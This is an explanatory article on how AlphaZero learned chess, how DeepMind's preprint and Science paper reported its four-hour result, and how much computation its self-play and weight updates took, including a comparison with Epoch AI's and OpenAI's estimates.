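# How much computing AlphaZero's hours of chess training took

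## What did DeepMind say AlphaZero achieved in four hours?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, introduced it in December 2017. Until then, the strongest chess programs had judged positions by features that human experts chose and weighted. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned from the results of games against itself. DeepMind measured it against Stockfish, a free chess program (or "engine") that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship.

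AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, according to a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, appeared in *Science* in December 2018 and also gives four hours for chess. The figure is wall-clock time, meaning the time from start to finish regardless of how many chips are running. AlphaZero's training used more than 5,000 chips.

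### The training loop

AlphaZero is built around a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. One network evaluation takes a single position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The weights are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless at first.

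Before every move in training, the program ran 800 simulations rather than simply playing the move its network rated highest. Each simulation started from the position on the board and followed one path through a tree of possible continuations. It favoured moves that the network gave a high probability, moves that had led to good positions so far, and moves that the search had not yet tried much. When a simulation reached a position that was new to the tree, the network evaluated it, and the estimate was added to the averages for the moves that led there. After 800 simulations, the search had visited some moves many times and others hardly at all.

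For the first 30 plies of a training game (a ply is one move by one player), the program chose moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited each one, which kept the games varied. After that, it played the most-visited move. The papers are vague about this cutoff, but Matthew Lai of DeepMind clarified it on the TalkChess forum, posting as matthewlai (2018) in *Alphazero news*.

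When a game ends, every position in it becomes a small lesson. The trainer knows how the search divided its visits among the moves (call this π) and who won (z). It compares these with the network's own move probabilities (p) and forecast (v), and adjusts the weights (θ) to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the network's predicted result gets further from the actual result, and the second grows as its move probabilities get further from those produced by the search. The third penalizes large weights, and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty. Each adjustment of the weights, computed from a batch of 4,096 positions, is a training step. The full chess run had 700,000 steps and 44 million games.

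The loop works because a search that runs the network hundreds of times usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training moves that guess closer to the search's choice, so the next search starts from a better guess and both keep improving.

AlphaZero played games and trained at the same time. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, a new network had to beat the current best one by a margin of 55% before it could generate games. Silver and colleagues dropped that test for AlphaZero and always used the latest weights to generate games. The training settings that Lai posted in *Alphazero news* (2018) include a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which works out to a new network about every 46 seconds over a nine-hour run.

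AlphaZero's games and its training steps ran on different generations of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural network arithmetic. The games were played on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, which can run a network but not train one. The training steps ran on a few dozen second-generation TPUs, which can do both.

### The claim and its conditions

DeepMind wrote in the preprint that AlphaZero "outperformed Stockfish after just 4 hours (300k steps)". In *Science*, it changed this to "first outperformed", which is a little more careful. The four-hour figure fits the step count, because if 700,000 steps took nine hours at an even pace, AlphaZero reached step 300,000 after about 3 hours and 50 minutes.

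"Outperformed" refers to Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among Stockfish and successive versions of the network at one second per move. They fitted ratings to the results, with Stockfish's rating set to its publicly available value. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's at 300,000 training steps. They don't give the number of games behind the ratings in the preprint, and they warn that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess.

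For evaluation, AlphaZero ran on a machine with four TPUs and searched about 80,000 positions a second. One second is a short time for a chess engine, but it allowed a search about a hundred times the size of the 800-simulation searches in the training games. The strength measured at four hours is that of the network combined with this larger search.

The time limit per move also affects when in training AlphaZero overtakes Stockfish. In the US Chess forum thread *AlphaZero*, one reader of the preprint's graph of strength against thinking time noted that AlphaZero was only slightly stronger than Stockfish at one second a move, and clearly weaker at a tenth of a second. Silver and colleagues emphasized the longer time limits on the same graph, where AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did. If they had rated the networks at a tenth of a second a move, AlphaZero would presumably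 have overtaken Stockfish later, or not at all. At a minute a move, it might have done so sooner.

In the settings that Lai posted, the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, fell tenfold at 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps. The reported crossing is right at the second cut. Networks often improve quickly after such a cut, so the four-hour mark may depend partly on when DeepMind made it. The result doesn't seem to be the luck of a single run, since Silver and colleagues report in *Science* that all their independent runs reached similar performance.

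Training continued for another five hours after AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, and the network from the end of the run played the well-known matches. In the preprint's 100-game match against Stockfish, played at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. For *Science*, DeepMind played 1,000 new games, with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Neither paper reports such a match for the four-hour network.

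None of the 5,000 self-play chips were used in these matches either. AlphaZero played on a single machine with 44 ordinary processor cores and four TPUs, which Silver and colleagues identify in *Science* as first-generation. According to matthewlai, most of the cores sat idle during play and were there only because the machine came with them. Stockfish, which can't use TPUs, ran on 64 processor threads in the first match and 44 cores in the second.

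### What changed between the preprint and *Science*

The chess times are the same in both papers, but the Go times and the number of chips that trained the network are very different. AlphaGo Lee, in the table below, is the version of DeepMind's Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation TPUs playing games | 5,000 | 5,000 |
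| Second-generation TPUs training the network | 64 | 16 |
| Chess: passes Stockfish | 4 hours (300,000 steps) | 4 hours (300,000 steps) |
| Chess: whole run | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Go: passes AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours (165,000 steps) | 30 hours (74,000 steps) |
| Go: whole run | 34 hours | 13 days |

DeepMind seems never to have explained the new Go figures in public. In *AlphaZero*, the blog post that announced the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote only that the paper "confirms and updates those preliminary results". In March 2019, Yamashita (2019) compared the two papers' training tables in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to the Computer-go mailing list, and asked whether the difference was a typo. Yamashita also found that the number of Go training games had risen from 21 million to 140 million. No reply from DeepMind has surfaced.

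A typo is unlikely, because each set of numbers is consistent. At an even pace, the preprint's 34-hour run reaches 165,000 steps after 8 hours, exactly as reported. The 13-day run reaches 74,000 steps after about 33 hours, close to the reported 30. The number of games per training step rose from 30 to 200, so the later network had played about 15 million games by the time it passed AlphaGo Lee, compared with 5 million for the earlier one, and it makes sense that it needed fewer steps. The starting learning rate also changed, from 0.2 for all three games in the preprint to 0.02 for Go in the settings that Lai posted. All this points to a new Go run with different settings, though it is unclear why DeepMind wanted one.

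The drop from 64 training chips to 16 is harder to explain, since the chess run still took nine hours for the same 700,000 steps. Google mounted second-generation TPUs four to a board, so 16 boards would carry 64 chips. The two papers may therefore describe the same hardware in different units, though this is conjecture. Alternatively, 16 chips may have been enough to train at the same speed.

The preprint gives AlphaZero's search speed in chess as 80,000 positions a second, but the *Science* paper gives 60,000. When a forum member asked about the difference, DeepMind's Lai replied in *Alphazero news* that he believed the first figure came from the opening position alone and the second from all the moves of the games.

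In the 2017 abstract, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero had reached a superhuman level in all three games "within 24 hours". The *Science* abstract also drops that claim and gives no training time. The claim would no longer have been true, because AlphaZero now needed 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee at Go.

### How the coverage blurred it

The preprint's main text gives the 700,000 steps and the four hours, but the nine hours for the full chess run appear only in a table near the back, so someone who read only the main text could easily conclude that all 700,000 steps took four hours. The analyst Shimmin made this claim in *The Chess Dominance of Google's AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips*, and CDRinfo published the same claim in nearly the same words. In *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, written for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Crowder (2018)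 said that AlphaZero played all 44 million games in the four hours. At an even pace, it would have played about 19 million by then. The Week's *Google's AI became the world's best chess player in just four hours* understated the number, referring to "thousands" of games.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess. Its search needs them to determine which moves are legal and when a game is over. ScienceAlert was therefore wrong to report that AlphaZero spent the four hours learning the rules. A Guardian story that Garry Kasparov's website reposted, *AlphaZero AI beats champion chess program after teaching itself in four hours*, made the same mistake.

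The most common mistake was to credit the match result to the network as it stood after four hours of training. In *AlphaZero Chess*, on the website Chess.com, Doggers wrote of a 64–36 win "after just four hours of self-training". McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, opens by saying that four hours of self-play were enough to beat Stockfish in a match, even though he correctly reports that those four hours covered 300,000 of the 700,000 steps in a nine-hour run. The mistake makes AlphaZero's training look faster than it was, because the network that won the match had trained for more than twice as long.

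The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) gives both the four and the nine hours correctly, but it confuses the training hardware with the match hardware. It compares the 5,064 training chips with the 64 processor threads that Stockfish used in the match, and concludes that the two sides were not on an equal footing. AlphaZero played the match on four TPUs, so the proper comparison is four TPUs against 64 threads, though whether that was fair is still debatable. The Register also reports a calculation by the AI researcher and chess master Jose Camacho Collados as "roughly two years" of training per TPU. That figure only makes sense as a total for all the chips, because 5,000 chips running for four hours do as much work as one chip running for a little over two years.

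Some reports, such as VentureBeat (2018), correctly distinguished what the 5,000 and 16 training chips, the nine hours and the four match TPUs each referred to. Julian Togelius, who works on game-playing AI at New York University, had singled out the 5,000 TPUs when the preprint was new. The NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *DeepMind's Go playing software can now beat you at two more games* reproduces his remarks.

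Silver and colleagues published the chip counts in the preprint's main text, in the same sentence as the 700,000 steps. They gave them again in *Science*, with the words "during training only" to distinguish these chips from the match machine's. The counts are missing from the places where most people look. The preprint's abstract gives the hours but not the chips. The 2018 blog post by Silver and colleagues gives the four hours, the nine hours and the match machine's four TPUs, but not the 5,000 TPUs that generated the training games.

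## How much computation did the nine hours contain?

AlphaZero's chess training took roughly 10²² arithmetic operations (a one followed by 22 zeros), and more than 99% of them went into playing the training games. Neither of DeepMind's papers gives a total, but DeepMind published enough numbers to estimate one with a few assumptions.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI systems, describes two standard ways to estimate training computation in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The first is based on the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the program achieved. The second is based on the program and multiplies the operations needed to process one example by the number of examples. Epoch AI prefers the second method because utilisation is hard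 to guess, but recommends doing both as a check. For the few systems on which it tried both, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most.

The second method needs an addition for AlphaZero. Epoch AI's formula covers the examples a network learns from, which most systems get ready-made, but AlphaZero had to produce its own by playing. Its total therefore includes both self-play compute, the operations used to generate games, and update compute, the operations used to adjust the weights.

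### Chip time

The simplest measure is TPU-hours, which can be calculated without knowing anything about the chips. Running 5,000 TPUs for nine hours makes 45,000 TPU-hours, so a single chip would have needed a little over five years. The first four hours account for 20,000 TPU-hours, or 2.3 years on one chip. DeepMind reported both the number of chips and the training time, although the *Science* paper gives the time as "approximately" nine hours. The calculation assumes that all 5,000 chips worked from start to finish. The second-generation TPUs that trained the network add 576 TPU-hours if there were 64 of them, and 144 if there were 16.

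In a note to the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues describe the first-generation TPU as "roughly similar in inference speed to a Titan V GPU", though they warn that the two designs are not directly comparable. Inference means running a network rather than training it. The Titan V was a graphics card that Nvidia began selling in the same month as the preprint came out. By this comparison, one Titan V would also have needed about five years to play AlphaZero's training games.

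The number of chip-hours AlphaZero's training took depends on the chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports how Google's engineers tested the TPU against the Nvidia K80, an older card with two chips that many researchers used in 2015. On one image-like network, a TPU did the work of about 25 K80 chips. At that ratio, AlphaZero's games would have taken more than a million K80 chip-hours, or about 130 years on one chip.

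### The most the chips could have done

At the centre of a first-generation TPU is a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 small units. Each of them multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the result to a running total, 700 million times a second. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so the peak speed is

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second,

which is the figure that Jouppi and colleagues give. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 162 million chip-seconds. At full speed throughout, the chips would have performed 1.5 × 10²² operations, of which 6.6 × 10²¹ would have come before the four-hour mark. Self-play can't have used more than this.

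The TPU's peak speed applies only to 8-bit integers, which can take 256 values. Networks normally train with more precise numbers, and software then rounds the weights to 8 bits for a chip like this one. The TPU also accepts 16-bit numbers, but it runs at half speed if either the weights or the values passing through the network have 16 bits, and at a quarter speed if both do. AlphaZero's use of 8-bit integers is an assumption, but the calculations below show that its reported speed makes the alternatives unlikely.

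Real programs fall short of the peak because chips wait for data or for each other. Epoch AI measured utilisation between 30% and 75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs, and suggests assuming 40% when nothing better is known. That would give 6 × 10²¹ operations for AlphaZero. DeepMind published the size of the network and the speed of the search, which provide a better basis for an estimate.

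### The cost of one network evaluation

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each layer computes new values for every square of the board from the old values on that square and its neighbours. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for chess engine programmers, describes the network's structure, citing the supplement to the *Science* paper. The network starts with one convolutional layer, followed by 19 "residual blocks" of two layers each. A residual block adds its input back to its output, which helps training and adds almost no computation. Each layer has 256 filters, so it produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

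To produce one of those numbers, a layer looks at a patch of 3 × 3 squares with 256 values on each. It multiplies every value by a weight and adds up the results, which takes 2,304 multiplications and about as many additions. For all the numbers on all the squares, the cost of a layer is

2 × (3 × 3) × 256 × 256 × 64 ≈ 75.5 million operations.

The 38 layers in the residual blocks therefore take 2.87 billion operations. The first layer takes only 35 million, because its input has just 119 values per square, describing the current position and the last few. After the final block the network splits into two "heads", one for the move probabilities and one for the expected result. The move head has another layer of the usual size and a small one with 73 outputs per square, one for each way a piece might leave it. If both layers use 3 × 3 patches, they add about 0.1 billion operations. The other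 head adds a negligible number.

One network evaluation therefore takes 3.0 billion operations. Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, which would give 1.5 billion.

### From one evaluation to 44 million games

Silver and colleagues report in the preprint that the 800 simulations before each training move took 40 milliseconds. If each chip worked on one game at a time, 162 million chip-seconds were enough for 4.05 billion moves. That averages 92 moves per game over 44 million games, or 46 by each player.

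DeepMind didn't report the average length of the training games, but 92 plies is ordinary for a game of chess, which supports the assumption of one game per chip. If each chip had run two games at once, with 40 milliseconds per move in each, the games would have averaged 184 plies. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), a GitHub copy of DeepMind's outline of the program, also supports the assumption. The program it outlines starts 5,000 "actors", each of which plays one game after another, and 5,000 is also the number of chips.

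| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation TPUs | 5,000 | Reported |
| Training time | 9 hours | Reported |
| Share of that time the chips were busy | 100% | Assumed |
| Time per move | 40 milliseconds | Reported |
| Games in progress on each chip | 1 | Assumed |
| Moves played | 4.05 billion | Calculated |
| Simulations per move | 800 | Reported |
| Network evaluations per simulation | 1 | Assumed |
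| Operations per network evaluation | 3.0 billion | Calculated from the reported network |
| **Self-play compute** | **9.7 × 10²¹ operations** | Calculated |

A common unit for totals of this size is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlphaZero's self-play therefore took about 110 petaflop/s-days, with about 50 of them, or 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, in the first four hours.

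This count partly depends on the hardware method, because the number of moves comes from the chip time. An independent count would start from the 44 million games and their average length. Each ply added to the average length adds about 10²⁰ operations to the total, so an average of 80 plies would give 8.4 × 10²¹ operations and an average of 120 would give 1.3 × 10²². At an average of 141 plies, the total would reach the most that the chips could have done.

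The training games were probably shorter than the ones DeepMind chose to publish. Most of the sample games against Stockfish in Silver and colleagues' preprint lasted at least 60 moves a side, or about 120 plies. But those games were all decisive, and Stockfish resigned only after being hopelessly lost for ten moves in a row.

### Is that speed plausible?

Running 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds means 20,000 a second on each chip. This is exactly a quarter of the 80,000 positions a second that Silver and colleagues give for the match machine, which had four TPUs. The agreement supports both figures, but it may be weak evidence, since DeepMind could have calculated one from the other.

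At 3.0 billion operations per evaluation, each chip performed 60 trillion operations a second, or 65% of its peak. The preprint has the same statistics for shogi and Go, so the calculation can be repeated for those games. The networks differ mainly in board size, which is 81 squares in shogi and 361 points in Go.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (reported) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
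| Training games (reported) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time for 800 simulations (reported) | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Average plies per game | 92 | 113 | 146 |
| Operations per evaluation | 3.0 billion | 3.9 billion | 16 billion |
| Operations per second on each chip | 60 trillion | 39 trillion | 65 trillion |
| Utilisation | 65% | 43% | 71% |

The game lengths are believable for all three games, which would be unlikely if the chips had spent much of their time idle or if the thinking times meant something else. The chess and Go figures also imply about the same chip speed, since an evaluation in Go needs a little over five times as much arithmetic as one in chess and takes five times as long.

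Shogi fits less well, because its evaluations need about 30% more arithmetic than those of chess but take twice as long. The network can't be the reason, because Silver and colleagues report in *Science* that the match machine's speed in shogi was 60,000 positions a second, which works out to 64% of the peak. Perhaps the code that handled the rules of shogi was slow in 2017.

Jouppi and colleagues at Google ran six networks on the TPU, including two convolutional networks they labeled CNN0 and CNN1. CNN0 reached 86 trillion operations a second and CNN1 only 14.1 trillion. They say one was AlphaGo and the other was Inception, a network for recognizing images, but they don't say which was which.

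CNN0 is almost certainly AlphaGo. It processed eight inputs at once and used each weight 2,888 times every time the chip loaded it. A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, and 361 × 8 = 2,888. CNN1 has 13 pooling layers, which shrink an image as it passes through the network and are typical of Inception.

CNN0, a close relative of AlphaZero's network, ran at 93% of the chip's peak, well above AlphaZero's 65%. But the 93% figure is generous. The chip's internal counters show its grid of multipliers working only 78% of the time on CNN0, and Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of measurement don't quite agree. Neither includes delays caused by the host, the ordinary computer that feeds the TPU. For CNN0, exchanging data with the host took about half as long as the TPU's own work. If none of this exchange had overlapped with the arithmetic, CNN0's speed would have dropped from 86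 trillion operations a second to 57 trillion, close to AlphaZero's 60 trillion.

AlphaZero's network also fits the chip well. Its layers take 256 values per square and produce 256, which exactly fills the chip's 256 × 256 grid of multipliers. CNN1 ran slowly partly because many of its layers were too thin to fill the grid, so about half of the multipliers did no useful work even when the grid was running.

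Memory was the harder problem, because the TPU has to load the network's roughly 23 million weights again for every pass. At the chip's memory speed of 34 gigabytes a second, this takes 0.7 milliseconds, so at most 58 passes fit into 40 milliseconds. To complete 800 simulations in that time, AlphaZero had to evaluate about 14 positions in each pass. It must therefore have run simulations in groups, although the pseudocode that erenon copied shows them one at a time.

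The speed also makes it much more likely that AlphaZero used 8-bit numbers than 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers for either the weights or the values, the TPU can't exceed 46 trillion operations a second. Even at that limit, AlphaZero could only have run 20,000 simulations a second if nearly a quarter of them had skipped the network. Some certainly did, because a simulation that reaches checkmate or a draw takes its result from the rules, but a quarter seems too many.

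### The cost of adjusting the weights

Learning from a position costs more than evaluating it. The training chips first run the network forwards, as in an evaluation, and then work backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change. Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so each position costs as much as three evaluations. With 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, the update compute was

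700,000 × 4,096 × 3 × 3.0 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 0.3 petaflop/s-days. That is less than 0.3% of the self-play compute.

The training steps' share of the computation is so small because AlphaZero needed 800 evaluations to produce each position and the equivalent of only three to learn from it. The training steps also drew only 2.9 billion positions from the 4.05 billion that self-play had produced, so each position was used less than once on average. Applying the standard formula to the training steps alone will therefore miss almost all the computation.

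The same calculation helps to settle whether training used 64 chips, as in the preprint, or 16, as in *Science*. Performing 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in nine hours requires about 800 trillion operations a second. Google rated a board of four second-generation TPUs at 180 trillion, or 45 trillion per chip. Sixteen chips could have reached at most 720 trillion, which is too slow, while 64 would have needed to run at only 28% of their rated speed. Unless the *Science* paper describes the run wrongly in some other way, its "16 second-generation TPUs" were very probably 16 boards of four chips each.

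### How far could the total move?

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the inputs that affect self-play, since even a tenfold error in the update compute would barely change the total. The table gives the total under different assumptions and the game length each implies.

| Assumption | Self-play operations | Utilisation | Average plies per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated above | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 65% | 92 |
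| Chips ran at the speed of the 2018 match | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 51% | 72 |
| A quarter of the chip time was idle | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 49% | 69 |
| Both of these | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 39% | 54 |
| Half of each search came from the previous one | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 33% | 92 |
| Chips ran at their peak throughout | 1.5 × 10²² | 100% | 141 |

The slower speed, 63,000 positions a second on four TPUs, comes from the supplement to the *Science* paper, as quoted by a forum member in *Alphazero news*. It is an average over entire games, with a standard deviation of 13,000. The preprint gives 80,000 positions a second but doesn't explain how DeepMind measured it. If that figure and the 40 milliseconds per training move came from positions that the program could search unusually fast, the typical training move took longer and the chips got through fewer moves.

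It is hard to say how much of the time the chips were idle. A TPU stops whenever its host can't supply positions fast enough, but some evidence suggests that AlphaZero's hosts could keep up. DeepMind's Matthew Lai wrote in *Alphazero news* that most of the match machine's 44 processor cores were idle, and the standard TPU servers that Jouppi and colleagues describe had nearly as many cores, 36 for four TPUs. If the self-play machines were similar, they should have kept up too. Still, with 5,000 chips, some machines will have failed or started late, and each new version of the network had to reach all of them.

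Reuse of the search tree could make the biggest difference. After a move, the part of the old tree below that move is still relevant. AlphaGo Zero kept that part, and Silver and colleagues state in the preprint that AlphaZero's search was identical unless they specified otherwise. But the pseudocode in erenon's copy starts an empty tree for every move, evaluates the current position and then runs 800 new simulations, which makes 801 evaluations. If AlphaZero kept the relevant part of the old tree and counted its simulations towards the 800, it might have needed only about 400 new ones per move.

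This would halve the total only if the games still averaged 92 plies, which would mean the chips were idle for half of the nine hours. If the chips were busy throughout, they would have played twice as many moves for the same total, but the games would have averaged 184 plies. Both seem unlikely, so AlphaZero probably ran close to 800 new simulations for every move.

Game length is uncertain for other reasons. Early in training, when both sides play almost at random, checkmates are rare and games can run long. The pseudocode stops them at 512 plies and scores them as draws. Later games may have ended early by resignation, as they did in AlphaGo Zero's training, although the pseudocode doesn't include resignation. With or without it, an average much below 60 plies would be surprising.

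The whole run therefore probably took between 5 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²² operations, or about 60 to 170 petaflop/s-days. The best single estimate is 10²². The upper end is much more certain than the lower, because it depends only on the number of chips, their peak speed and the hours. For the four hours AlphaZero took to pass Stockfish, the range is about 2 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²¹ operations, and the best estimate is a little over 4 × 10²¹.

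## Why do published estimates differ about a hundredfold?

Epoch AI lists AlphaZero's training at 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about a ninetieth of the 9.7 × 10²¹ calculated above. The gap is probably due to different definitions of training, because the lower figure fits the work of the few dozen chips that adjusted the weights, without the 5,000 that played the games. A bad guess about utilisation or game length couldn't produce a gap that wide.

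The other well-known estimate is in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which charts the computation used for notable AI systems since 2012. AlphaZero is near the top, close to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI evidently counted self-play for AlphaGo Zero and probably did for AlphaZero too.

### Epoch AI's entry for AlphaZero

Epoch AI's figure comes from a table of the number of processors used to train AI models. The table lists 5,064 for AlphaZero, the sum of the preprint's 5,000 self-play chips and 64 training chips. No model in the table used more until the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Yet AlphaZero's operation count is close to that of Inception v3, a 2015 image-recognition network listed at 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations.

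The two numbers can't both describe the same chips. Spread over 5,064 chips for nine hours, 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations would be 0.7 trillion a second on each, less than 1% of a first-generation TPU's peak. Without the self-play chips, the number is easy to reproduce:

64 × 180 trillion × 32,400 seconds × 30% ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

A utilisation of 30% is at the bottom of the range that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical for large training runs. The speed is a bigger problem because 180 trillion operations a second is the rating of a four-chip board. At 45 trillion per chip, the result falls to 2.8 × 10¹⁹, close to the 2.6 × 10¹⁹ calculated above from the training steps. If the entry was calculated this way, it is about four times too high even as an estimate of update compute.

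The preprint's Go run lasted 34 hours. In that time, 64 chips at the correct 45 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation would also have performed 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The entry could therefore describe chess with the wrong chip speed or Go with the right one, but in both cases it omits the computing used for self-play.

This is still an inference. Epoch AI's database has notes on individual estimates, and the one for AlphaZero would be the place to check it. The general documentation doesn't cover the AlphaZero entry.

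The documentation does show how such a figure could arise. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, staff enter training compute as reported by the developer, or calculate it from GPU-hours or "backpropagation gradient updates", meaning training steps. For most networks, both calculations cover the same work, because the chips that process the examples also adjust the weights. For AlphaZero, only the calculation from chip-hours includes self-play. Neither *Records* nor *Estimation* has a rule for this case, and Epoch AI's preferred formula leaves self-play out.

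Epoch AI also labels its estimates by uncertainty. It expects the true value to be within a factor of three of a "Confident" estimate and within a factor of about 30 of a "Speculative" one. "Speculative" is the loosest label, so none of the labels covers a ninetyfold gap.

### The same calculation for AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind introduced two months before AlphaZero, learned in much the same way. Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and here the match with update compute is even better. DeepMind's longest run of the program lasted 40 days, with 3.1 million training steps of 2,048 positions each. The network had 40 residual blocks, so one evaluation took about 34 billion operations. Multiplying by three for learning from a position, as before, gives

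3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 34 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

In self-play, the program played 29 million games over those 40 days, running 1,600 simulations before each move. At 200 moves a game, that comes to 3.2 × 10²³ operations, almost 500 times the listed figure.

DeepMind also reported a shorter AlphaGo Zero run, with a network half as deep, that played 4.9 million games in 72 hours. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that this run took 6,380 TPUs for self-play alone. Counting games, moves and simulations in the same way as before gives about 2.6 × 10²² operations for its self-play, so the choice of run changes AlphaGo Zero's total more than tenfold.

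| | AlphaZero, chess | AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play compute | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Update compute | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Listed by Epoch AI | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Plotted by OpenAI | Value not given | About 1.5 × 10²³ |

Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero seems to have been much higher a few years ago. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) analysed an early version of Epoch's database and treated AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, as record-setting systems. They wouldn't be records under today's entries, which put both below the 1.9 × 10²¹ operations listed for the older AlphaGo Lee. The paper's trend line for the largest systems also reached 3 × 10²³ operations by December 2017, which would make little sense if AlphaGo Zero had been listed at 6.5 × 10²⁰.

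Most likely, the old entry included self-play and somebody later removed it. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which runs to July 2025, doesn't mention such a change. Anyone comparing AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero should therefore take both numbers from the same version of the database. Combining an AlphaGo Zero figure from 2022 with today's AlphaZero figure would make it look as if one program used thousands of times more computing than the other.

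### What OpenAI plotted

OpenAI didn't publish the numbers behind its chart, but AlphaGo Zero's can be worked out. The chart's title gives a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI calculated AlexNet's training in two ways and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. That puts AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1,600 to 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Updating the network would account for only 7.5 petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI must have included self-play. The total is about half the 3.2 × 10²³ estimated above for the 40-day run, but OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

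AlphaZero's value is harder to recover because OpenAI's published calculations for eleven systems don't include it, and neither the chart nor the text identifies the game. When the chart came out in May 2018, only the preprint's runs were public. With self-play included, they come to about 110 petaflop/s-days for chess, 100 for shogi and 460 for Go, or 670 together. The chart's vertical axis is marked only at every hundredfold increase, so all of these except shogi would fall between the marks for 100 and 10,000. AlphaZero's position near AlphaGo Zero on the chart therefore doesn't show which figure OpenAI used.

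### Does self-play belong in the total?

In one exchange on an online forum, a participant was surprised that AlphaZero had used about 100,000 times as much computation per weight as AlexNet. Another replied that the comparison was uneven because AlexNet's figure covered only learning, while AlphaZero's also covered making the examples, with 800 evaluations for every move. They argued that the figures would be much closer if both networks had learned from examples that people provided, such as human games. The first participant agreed and suggested counting the computation for updating the weights separately from the computation for creating good enough data.

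In its chess training, AlphaZero, with about 23 million weights, used about 50,000 times as many operations per weight as AlexNet, which had about 60 million. Most of that difference comes from self-play, since the ratio without it is about 150. Most of the remaining difference comes from the number of examples. AlphaZero learned from 2.9 billion positions, while AlexNet processed 1.2 million images 90 times each, or 108 million in all.

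Leaving self-play out is reasonable when the question is how much computation a network needs to learn from given data. People took and labelled the photographs AlexNet learned from, and nobody converts that work into operations. Counting the work of producing data for AlphaZero but not for AlexNet makes AlphaZero look worse because it needed no human examples. AlphaZero's games can also be reused, so someone with a copy of all 44 million could probably train a similar network with little more computation than the updates took.

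But nobody had those games before the run, and AlphaZero couldn't play the later, stronger games until it had learned from the earlier ones. Anyone repeating DeepMind's experiment from the rules alone would have to do that work again. OpenAI wanted to measure the computation used to train a single model because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. By that standard, self-play belongs in the total because it made the network strong.

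DeepMind could get its four-hour result because thousands of chips were playing games at once. A count that leaves out those chips may be useful for comparing learning methods, but not for explaining the training time. Publishing self-play compute and update compute separately would serve both purposes.

### Smaller disagreements over counting

Several other choices change the total, though most of them matter much less.

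OpenAI and Epoch AI both count integer operations, although the "FL" in FLOP stands for "floating-point", the format computers normally use for fractions. Most of AlphaZero's arithmetic probably used 8-bit integers, so excluding integer operations could discard nearly all the self-play and leave little more than the update compute. OpenAI counts every addition or multiplication as one operation at any precision. For older models, Epoch AI reports integer operations without adjusting for precision. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier manual, says the database doesn't track precision, so a reader can't make the adjustment from the operation count either.

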